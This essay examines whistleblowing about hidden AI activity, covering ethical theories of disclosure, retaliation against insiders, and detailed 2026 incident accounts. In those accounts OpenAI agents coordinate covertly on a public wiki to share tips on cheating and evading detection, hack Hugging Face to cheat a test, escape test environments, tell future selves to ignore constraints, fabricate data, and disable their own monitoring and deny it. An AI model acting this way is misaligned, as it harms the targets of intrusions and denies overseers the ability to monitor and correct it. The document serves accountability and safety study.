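# Whistleblowing about hidden AI activity: when disclosure helps and when it backfires

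## What hidden AI activity is and how it gets reported

Whistleblowing about hidden AI activity is when an insider tells someone outside an AI project what the people running it have kept from the authorities and the public. The secret can be a capability, an accident, a way of using a model inside a company, or a whole project. Frontier developers hold most of these secrets. They are the handful of companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments hold others. In older industries, whistleblowers have exposed fraud and unsafe products, and have often lost their careers as a result. Disclosures about AI carry a further risk, because news of what one developer or state can do may push its rivals to go faster.

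### Four kinds of hidden activity

An unreleased capability is something a model can do that nobody outside the developer knows about. Companies already use new systems in-house, sometimes long before the public gets them, and according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), they may have strategic and economic reasons to keep their best future systems internal permanently. Anthropic staff, for example, used the Mythos Preview model widely in the later stages of its development. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic then chose to publish detailed test results, including a large jump in cyber capabilities, before releasing the model.

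An undisclosed incident occurs when a model does harm, or nearly does, and the developer keeps quiet about it. One example is OpenAI's German wiki incident of 2026, which involved one of the company's agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own).

Internal use of AI can be risky even when no accident has occurred. A model that helps to build its successor has access to code, training data and safety research, and it could corrupt all three if its goals are off or someone has tampered with it. OpenAI has said that its research team used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. OpenAI volunteered this, and the statement isn't alarming in itself. But outsiders still don't know how long the agent ran without a human steering it, what share of its changes a human expert reviewed, or whether anyone had tested its ability to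 fool the systems monitoring it, so they can't tell how worried to be. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers disclose all of these details.

The closest precedent for a secret state AI project comes from surveillance. Edward Snowden took classified files from the US National Security Agency and revealed a government surveillance programme. Jing's *Speaking Truth to Power?* discusses his case alongside Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's book on the Soviet camps. Companies also hide whole projects, as Google did with Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China.

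An incident often leaves a victim or a trace outside the company, so outsiders can discover it. A hidden capability or internal use of AI usually leaves neither, and may not break any law. Revealing a state secret tends to carry criminal penalties.

### Whistleblowing, self-reporting and discovery from outside

In most definitions of whistleblowing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* entry, an insider goes outside the usual chain of command to reveal non-public information about illegal or immoral activity, with the intention of solving the problem. The entry's example is Tyler Shultz, who worked at the blood-testing company Theranos and in 2015 told a state regulator that the firm was deceiving people about its products.

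Definitions of whistleblowing that require illegal or immoral activity fit AI poorly, because a model can be dangerous even when everyone building it obeys the law and means well. The definition used by Transparency International, the anti-corruption organisation, fits better because it covers "hazardous" activities as well as corrupt and illegal ones, as *Whistleblowing in financial practice* records. Statutes are often narrower. Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that legal protection often depends on reporting a violation of the law, which is impossible if no law prohibits the dangerous activity.

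A company that reports on itself is not blowing the whistle, however bad the news. Self-reporting includes the system cards that developers publish with their models, incident reports to an authority after a serious safety event, and the quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use required by SB 53, a 2025 California law on frontier AI. Discovery by outsiders is a third category. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring, with the company's cooperation, and found several new vulnerabilities. Other outsiders have no such access, such as Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme without ever having worked for him.

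These reporting routes differ in who decides what is disclosed. The company decides what goes into a self-report. An outside evaluator chooses the questions, but the company controls the evaluator's access. A whistleblower needs nobody's permission but sees only one part of the organisation and sometimes has mixed motives. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020 and found an apparent moral motive in at least 87% of cases and a grudge in at least a third. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, treats whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and public reporting as separate instruments that add to one another.

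### Why so much depends on insiders

When a company releases a model, millions of people probe it and journalists report what goes wrong. Internal use produces no such public evidence. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes information about internal use as passing only from companies to outsiders, and only when companies choose. That is slightly too strong now that SB 53 requires summaries from developers and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks them to describe how they have used a model. But Charnock and colleagues observe that neither specifies what information about internal use a developer must hand over. The company therefore largely decides what goes into the document the regulator receives.

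Secrecy law widens the gap. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that many algorithms are hard for outsiders to scrutinize because they are proprietary, and proposes whistleblower protection to counter trade secrecy. Katyal's example is Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, who described how the firm had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles to target political advertising. Wylie risked liability for breaking non-disclosure agreements, and a series of federal inquiries followed.

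To show the value of insiders, Ganz and Koch report that whistleblowers in other industries bring 40% of fraud to light, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. I would not apply the 40% figure to AI, because fraud leaves accounts that an investigator can reconstruct and everyone agrees that it is wrong. Neither figure measures danger. Ganz and Koch's other argument applies better to AI. AI changes fast and few people outside the companies understand it, so employees will usually spot a problem before a regulator could.

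### From noticing to reaction

Every case goes through the same steps. Someone notices hidden AI activity, decides whether to report it, and chooses a reporting channel. The recipient checks the claim and acts on it, and then others react. Whistleblowing researchers have long studied the early steps. For example, *What Makes You a Whistleblower?* describes a model in which an observer labels an activity as wrong, weighs how serious it is, and then reports it. A disclosure can fail at any step, for different reasons at each.

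Hidden AI activity goes unnoticed when only a few people have access to a system, or when the danger has no agreed name yet. At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample understood the general scope of the wrongdoing they reported. An AI engineer may be less sure, because it can be hard to tell before release whether a system will be high-risk.

Fear and discouragement are the main reasons people decide not to report. Beri and Baker found that fear of retaliation weighed on 43–83% of their whistleblowers, doubt that anyone would act on 40–83%, and social pressure on 47–77%. The ranges are wide because the records often lacked this information. Ganz and Koch call the belief that nothing will happen the primary deterrent, but these figures don't show that it matters more than the other two. The fear was often justified, since 57–67% of the sample suffered retaliation. All 30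 of these people spoke up in the end, so the figures don't show how many others stayed silent.

Reports also differ by route, meaning the kind of recipient. Company management or the board can fix a problem fastest but may also have the most to hide. A regulator can investigate if a law gives it the power. Legislators can hold hearings and change the law, though seldom quickly. An outside evaluator may understand the evidence best but be unable to compel anything. The press reaches everyone, including rivals, and nobody can take a published story back. Half of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers began inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. The 2024 Right to Warn letter, from current and former employees of frontier developers, asked for safer versions of several of these routes.

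*Don't Blow the Whistle!* argues that open disclosure to people in authority is usually disastrous for both the whistleblower and their goal, that legal protection usually fails, and that leaking is more promising. Beri and Baker's cases cannot settle whether this is right, because their lists of notable whistleblowers left out people whose reports led to nothing.

The person who receives a report may believe a false claim or dismiss a true one, and both mistakes are more likely when there are many reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. The agency gives awards only when a case ends in sanctions, so many of the other tips may have been true, but someone still had to sort them all. Anyone sorting reports about AI also needs to understand the technology.

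A recipient who believes the report may still lack the legal power or the will to act. When the recipient does act, other people respond to the news. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal use, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own automated research. They also warn that revealing details of safeguards could help someone evade them. They are discussing company disclosures, but a rival would respond to the same facts if they were leaked.

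### When an insider may speak, and when an insider must

The business ethicist Richard De George, writing about engineers and unsafe products, gave the best-known answer to when an employee may go public. According to Lee's *DeGeorge's Conditions*, he considers it permissible if the harm will be "serious and considerable", the employees have told their superiors, and, getting no satisfaction, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, up to the board. It becomes a duty if they also have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

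The underlying argument is that employees owe their firm some loyalty, but a great enough harm outweighs it. Some philosophers reject the premise, arguing that if a job is only an exchange of money for labour, employees owe the firm no loyalty.

The conditions are hard to meet inside an AI company. The documents that would convince an impartial observer are on the company's systems. Going through every internal channel takes time and reveals the source to management. Kenyon, in *Repercussions and responsibility*, objects that the internal-channels condition assumes the employee has the standing to complain safely, and proposes that the duty to speak should grow with a person's privilege. The point has some force at the frontier developers, where many staff depend on their employer for a visa.

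The philosopher Michael Davis attacks the theory more broadly in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), arguing that it does not fit what we know about real whistleblowers. The theory rests on the ordinary duty to prevent harm, but that duty rarely requires people to wreck their own lives, as whistleblowing often does. Many whistleblowers expose wrongs, such as fraud, that threaten nobody with injury, and many prevent no harm at all. Davis's test case is Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who testified about the Challenger space shuttle to a presidential commission after the shuttle had been lost.

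Davis's alternative, quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, derives the obligation to speak "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm". On this account, people must speak if they belong to the organisation voluntarily, learned of the wrong through their work there, and believe, correctly and with good reason, that the work will contribute to a serious wrong unless they reveal it. If a developer were misreporting an engineer's safety tests to a regulator, De George would ask whether publicity is likely to prevent serious harm before calling disclosure a duty. Davis would find it enough that the engineer's tests are already part of the deception.

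The complicity account also fits some cases poorly. It covers only current insiders, so it leaves out Snowden, Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and any researcher who resigns from an AI company before speaking. Beri and Baker classed only 20–33% of their whistleblowers as complicit, although Davis could answer that he uses the term more loosely, to mean that a person's work contributes to the wrong. Defenders of De George reply that the supposed paradoxes rest on misreadings of both the theory and the famous cases.

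Neither account was designed to cover state secrets. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Delmas (2015) calls the unauthorised disclosure of classified information "political vigilantism", but argues that it can still be justified when it is suitably constrained and exposes something the public ought to know and deliberate about.

### What "helps" and "backfires" mean

Whether someone was right to disclose something is a separate question from whether the disclosure helped. A disclosure helps if things turn out better than they would have without it, counting the harm to the source and third parties as well as the harm it averts, and backfires if they turn out worse. A new law or a resignation after a disclosure therefore doesn't prove that it helped, since the change might have happened anyway. If an employee had leaked Mythos Preview's hacking ability a week before Anthropic announced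 it, the public would have gained a week's warning, but the employee might have lost their career.

Judging whether a disclosure helped requires guessing what would have happened if the insider had kept quiet. One clue is how long the activity had already lasted. In Beri and Baker's sample, 80% of the wrongdoing was ongoing. Where the end date was known, the wrongdoing had typically lasted about three years, though two cases had lasted 26 and 38 years. Activity hidden for that long would probably have stayed hidden longer without a disclosure, whereas a model due for release next month would soon have become public anyway.

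Harm to whistleblowers counts even when they accept it. *How should researchers cope with the ethical demands of discovering research misconduct?* considers scientists who expected that a report would achieve little and put them at serious risk. Reporting anyway may be admirable, but if their expectations are right, it can be self-destructive and do more harm than good.

De George's conditions cover whether publicity will prevent the harm, but not whether it will cause any. This omission hardly matters for an unsafe car, because a warning about one manufacturer's fuel tank does not help another build a more dangerous one. But a report that a developer has trained a model able to break into well-defended networks warns the defenders and also reveals to competitors that such a model is possible.

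## How OpenAI's undisclosed agent incidents came to light in 2026

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote thousands of messages on other people's websites, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Hugging Face announced its break-in within days. The public didn't learn of the website messages for more than three months, until two outside researchers found them. The Australian government didn't find out about the Medicare breach until September.

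### May and June: messages on a dormant wiki

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers that the public can edit. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. On 24 May, OpenAI agents assigned timed web-research tasks made their first successful edit. By early July they had made more than 15,000 edits under more than 3,700 user names. They used the pages as a message board to share answers and tips on cheating and avoiding detection.

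A moderator of the wiki was the first person to notice the posts, and deleted them as spam. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates the first clean-up to 2 June. But the agents made backup copies, and the traffic grew to about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June.

At least one OpenAI employee probably noticed the wiki next, 75 days before the public heard of it, though the evidence is circumstantial. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site the way a person would. The editing stopped the following day, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

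Other OpenAI agents, also in training, had meanwhile begun leaving messages for each other on the company's internal systems. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team saw some of this in late May, along with internet access that the agents weren't supposed to have. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and the security team opened an incident the next day. But the leaders handling it didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They fixed the problems they could see, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's own incident managers were the first people left uninformed, apparently because the warning never reached them and not because anyone meant to hide it.

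### July: two announcements about Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. On 11 July, agents taking an OpenAI test of hacking skill broke into its systems, looking for ways to cheat on the test. That weekend they spread through several of the platform's server clusters.

Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion, and on 16 July the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It told users that a system of autonomous agents had carried out the attack and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, but it didn't know which model had powered the agents or who was running them.

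OpenAI found out on 19 July, when a security alert led its investigators to the agents. On 20 July they connected the activity to Hugging Face, whose post was already public, which presumably made the match easier. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. The company later described this as disclosing "the very next day", which is fair if counted from when it made the connection, though the attack was ten days old by then. OpenAI also found that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which it had not been running on these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

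Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation. A day before the announcement, OpenAI had also volunteered details of a separate incident, in which it paused a pre-release model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

OpenAI's first account was incomplete. Reuters later reported that the agents had also compromised a customer of Modal, a cloud platform (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives had begun demanding more detail. The day before, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions on the grounds that the investigation was still going on. Hugging Face published a 23-page technical timeline on 27 July, which Fortune (2026)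 compared with OpenAI's update of seven bullet points. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, 36 days after its first announcement.

Some of that wait is easy to defend, since OpenAI's understanding of the attack was still changing in August. Its sparse early updates are harder to excuse, because the victim published far more in the same period.

### Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July

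Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Lau and colleagues report that the explanation given was a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. Nairametrics' *OpenAI agents hijack German website, share tactics to evade detection* (2026) adds that three versions of Claude had compromised the companies' live production systems.

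Nairametrics describes this disclosure as part of a wider scrutiny of AI agents prompted by the OpenAI incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among companies that reported incidents months after they happened. If that description covers the three break-ins, Anthropic's agents carried them out well before OpenAI's attack became news. The Hugging Face affair may then have prompted Anthropic to look for such incidents or to disclose them, but we can't tell which from the timing alone, or whether Anthropic would have published anyway.

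### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders study part of the evidence. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's own report.

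They had settled seven questions with OpenAI beforehand. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the hacking test had contributed. The agreed period, 26 June to 13 July, excluded the first warning signs in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The scope also excluded judging OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the investigation or its planned fixes, and asking whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern of incidents.

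Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators generous access. It first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents at work, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators objected that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The investigators estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

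The investigators could request data from OpenAI but could not search its systems. They also could not query the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. To check whether they had been given enough data, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

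Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR says it noticed no lying by the analysis agents but cannot rule it out.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty. METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes it. In a footnote, METR acknowledged that some judgement calls in the drafting were affected by its worry that other developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, though it stands by its substantive claims. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to be tactful that inspectors with legal powers would not have.

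The investigation's limited scope mattered more than any redaction. In another footnote, METR mentions that several OpenAI researchers said these models generally tended to set up improvised message boards, going back to at least May. METR did not look into whether there was a broader pattern because that was outside the investigation. Nine days later, the public learned about the German wiki.

### Late August: a search of the open web

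Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader turned AI researcher, found the activity on DseWiki in late August. Stan (2026) stresses in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that nobody had tipped them off and that they were not auditing OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack had made them wonder whether other agents had left traces on the internet. They asked the AI model Kimi K3 what kinds of websites an agent might be able to write to and went through its suggestions, which included early wikis. With two colleagues, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, they rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

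Several pieces of evidence link the posts to OpenAI, though none is conclusive. About half of the accounts had names suggesting a connection, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose a user name. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other customers. The strongest evidence is the visits from OpenAI's own network.

Other searchers soon joined in, and by 10 September volunteers calling themselves Swarmchasers believed they had traced agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds were small, and many lacked independent confirmation. The volunteers could read what the agents had posted, but for most of the new sites they couldn't tell which company was running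 the agents.

### 4 September: what insiders told Reuters

The researchers gave their findings to Reuters, which published the story on 4 September. NDTV reprinted it as *Rogue OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. The researchers could document what the agents had written but not what OpenAI's management knew, so Reuters relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter for that.

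Two of them said that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier and kept it secret while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Four described efforts to widen an internal investigation into such activity, which others in the company, including legal advisers, resisted. If they are right, somebody at OpenAI had tried to address the problem internally before any of this reached the press.

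Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, reports that unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. In the Reuters story as NDTV carried it, sources describe only officials keeping the incident secret and colleagues resisting a wider probe. That is serious, but different from executives silencing staff. Without further evidence, the weaker version is safer to rely on.

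OpenAI's spokesperson replied that "claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false". The spokesperson also said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that incident, and complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to let OpenAI see their findings before publication. Willison called the denial "quite narrow". It addresses the legal team's conduct but not the claim that officials knew about the wiki and chose not to announce it.

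Willison also found a cover-up hard to understand, since the evidence was on public websites. His doubt is reasonable, but the pages had been public since May, and nobody outside OpenAI had recognised what they were until somebody went looking.

### 5 September: misalignment as a research question

The next day OpenAI confirmed the incident in a post on X, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces in full. The company explained that it had until then treated misalignment, its term for a model acting against its developers' intentions, "largely as a research question" to write up in system cards and similar publications. It had followed its usual procedure for security incidents in the Hugging Face case because the agents had harmed the security of both companies. It saw the wiki incident as another example of behaviour it had already described. OpenAI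 added that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such cases.

OpenAI was right that there was no clear disclosure standard. Nolan reports that no US law required it to disclose the wiki, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, said the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not have covered these events. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents fits neither category cleanly.

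But the lack of a rule doesn't explain why OpenAI stayed silent, since it could have published anyway, as it had with the GitHub incident. OpenAI also claimed to have disclosed similar behaviour already, but Stan observes that it was publishing categories of risk while withholding particular instances. A sentence in a system card about agents using the internet in unintended ways is useful to researchers but doesn't tell a moderator in Germany where thousands of posts are coming from. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, regarded the agents' attempts to tamper with the wiki as attempted hacking, but OpenAI disagreed.

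Nolan notes that OpenAI also did not say in the statement what it had known about the wiki or when. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports that the company did not immediately answer Reuters' questions on the subject.

### A disclosure framework and its first cases

OpenAI published the rules it had promised on 16 September, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can now flag a possible case and ask for public disclosure. Safety and alignment staff then investigate what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and consider whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days and those that need a minor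 investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those where it may have to notify a third party, have no fixed deadline.

According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI said that the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slow track. There are good reasons to take longer over a complicated break-in, but this means the only firm targets apply to the cases outsiders least need to hear about quickly. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes that technical staff make the final decision on publishing. Because the scheme is voluntary, the company can still keep some incidents to itself, as Forlini (2026) points out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*.

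OpenAI released six cases with the framework and admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". In two of them, models in training wrote notes telling their future selves to disregard their normal constraints or conceal mistakes. In the third, a model used login keys left exposed online, but still failed to get the earnings figures it was looking for and made them up. In the fourth, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it would have something to cite. In the last two, agents shared information through channels OpenAI hadn't approved, including a public file-hosting site.

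Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives dates for two of the six, which makes it possible to separate slow detection from slow publication:

- An unreleased model in the Astra family, OpenAI's newest, wrote the rule-breaking notes on 18 July. OpenAI discovered them on 9 August and published 38 days later.
- The model that invented the earnings figures did so on 15 May. OpenAI found out after ten days and published 114 days after that.

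In the second case, nearly all of the delay came after OpenAI knew about the incident. Mediafax also reports that the company would now treat the file-sharing case as a top-priority incident under its expanded monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier view that agents trading messages on public websites were mainly a subject for research papers.

OpenAI chose the six incidents it disclosed, and it warned that they did not include every known case or show the full range of severity, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. Global News also reports that the company acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

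Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that further batches had brought the total to 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Few outsiders could have discovered such events themselves, so here the framework seems to have revealed something new.

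### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent breached the Australian Medicare portal in June, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The gap of about three months does not prove that OpenAI knew all along and said nothing, since its agents operated at Hugging Face for more than a week before anyone at the company noticed. But the comparison is uncomfortable for OpenAI, which contacted Hugging Face within a day of making the connection, after Hugging Face had already announced that somebody had attacked it. Australia had made no such announcement. In its statement of 5 September, OpenAI said it was still notifying parties that its models had affected "in less significant ways". If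 OpenAI had put a government health portal in that group, the government plainly disagreed with that assessment.

### Official inquiries up to December 2026

Questions in Congress began with the Hugging Face incident. On 31 July, a group of watchdog organisations and technology experts called on Congress to investigate. House Democrats Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI asking whether it knew of any similar cases. After the wiki story broke, Ryan said OpenAI had refused to answer. Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, then asked whether the company had stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union.

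Ryan promised hearings if the Democrats won the House in November. They won both chambers and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). OpenAI can decline to answer a letter, but it would find it much harder to refuse a subpoena.

EU law requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within days. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but it would not say when. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI reported the incident before or after Reuters made it public, which they would need to know to judge whether the legal requirement had worked.

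By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Some lawyers argue that such testing falls outside the Commission's reach because the law exempts research. The argument resembles OpenAI's explanation of 5 September, and it matters a great deal because the agents at Hugging Face were taking a test at the time. The Commission does not seem to have accepted it. Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December.

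### What each route revealed, and how late

The delays in the table run from the start of the activity unless the entry gives another starting point.

| Route | Case | What came out | What stayed hidden | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Hugging Face, 16 July | The break-in and how the attackers moved through its systems | Whose agents they were | 5 days |
| Outside searcher | DseWiki, 4 September | The agents' messages and signs of a link to OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's management knew | 103 days |
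| Insider to press | DseWiki, 4 September | That officials knew, and that a wider investigation met resistance | Who knew, and from what date | Weeks after officials learned of it |
| Mandatory report | OpenAI to the European Commission, on DseWiki | To the public, only that a report exists | Its contents and date | Unknown |
| Voluntary report | OpenAI on Hugging Face, 21 July | Whose agents they were | The breach of Modal's customer; most technical detail until 26 August | 10 days; 1 day after OpenAI made the connection |
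| Voluntary report | Anthropic, 30 July | Break-ins at three companies | Whether Anthropic would have published without the Hugging Face affair | Apparently months |
| Voluntary report | OpenAI's first six cases, 16 September | Behaviour inside training and testing that outsiders could hardly have found | Cases OpenAI chose not to include | 38 and 114 days after discovery, in the two cases with known dates |
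| Notice to the affected government | Medicare portal, September | The June breach | When OpenAI first knew | About three months |

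## How companies retaliate and what retaliation does

The people who told Reuters about the German wiki kept their names out of the story, and they had reasons to be careful. Staff at frontier developers often hold much of their wealth in company stock, and they use work systems that their employer can search. They also work in a small industry where word of a bad reference spreads quickly.

### Equity and the promise not to criticise

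In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity (stock they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising OpenAI. He had quit that April after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of work). By refusing, he risked losing about $2 million, which *OpenAI Exodus* puts at 85% of his family's net worth. He could then criticise the company but not tell everything he knew, because the confidentiality agreement he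 had signed on joining still applied. That agreement is a bigger obstacle than the exit agreement for anyone who wants to reveal an unreleased capability or an unreported accident.

*Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* (Getahun) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never enforced the equity clause and that he had been unaware of it. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise unless it was mutual. If Altman was right, nobody lost any stock, but the clause could still have kept people quiet, since a company rarely has to carry out a threat that nearly everyone obeys. Signing also meant hiding the agreement, so outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees were quiet because they were content or because they had signed.

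On 4 June 2024, a group of AI workers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* counts thirteen signatories, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, some of whom had already left. They asked frontier developers to make four commitments:

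- to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and never to use vested equity as a punishment for it;
- to set up an anonymous way of taking concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism, with trade secrets still protected;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

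The promise about confidential information was bound to be the hardest for companies to make, because the employee would decide whether the other channels had failed.

Equity can discourage people from speaking even when nobody threatens them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had been there for four months, and Anthropic's stock vests after six, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic took nothing from him, because he left before he had earned any stock. He offered this as a reason to believe him, since he no longer gained from a higher valuation, though he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's main rival. A colleague two months from vesting would have had a good reason to wait, and hidden activity can do a lot of harm in that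 time.

### Dismissal and the search for leakers

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in 2024, saying he had mishandled information. Aschenbrenner says this was a pretext and that he was fired for taking concerns about the company's security to its board. The blogger thezvi finds the claim credible, and thinks OpenAI made itself look worse by telling Aschenbrenner explicitly, by his account, which action had got him fired. De George's conditions for going public require an employee to try the board first. If Aschenbrenner is right, going to the board can be as risky for an employee as talking to a journalist.

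To punish a leaker, an employer first has to identify them. The Information reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team uses a special version of ChatGPT to do this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the team gives the system the text of a news article about the company's internal affairs. The system, which can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email, then looks for files or channels containing the same information and lists who had access to them. The report comes from one unnamed person, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

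Even if the method works as described, it identifies only the people who could have leaked. That barely narrows the search when thousands of employees can open a file. If a project is secret even inside the company, the list may have five names on it, four of them innocent. The tool also can't detect conversations on personal phones, which may be why investigators asked to look at some of those phones in September 2026.

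### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of that investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

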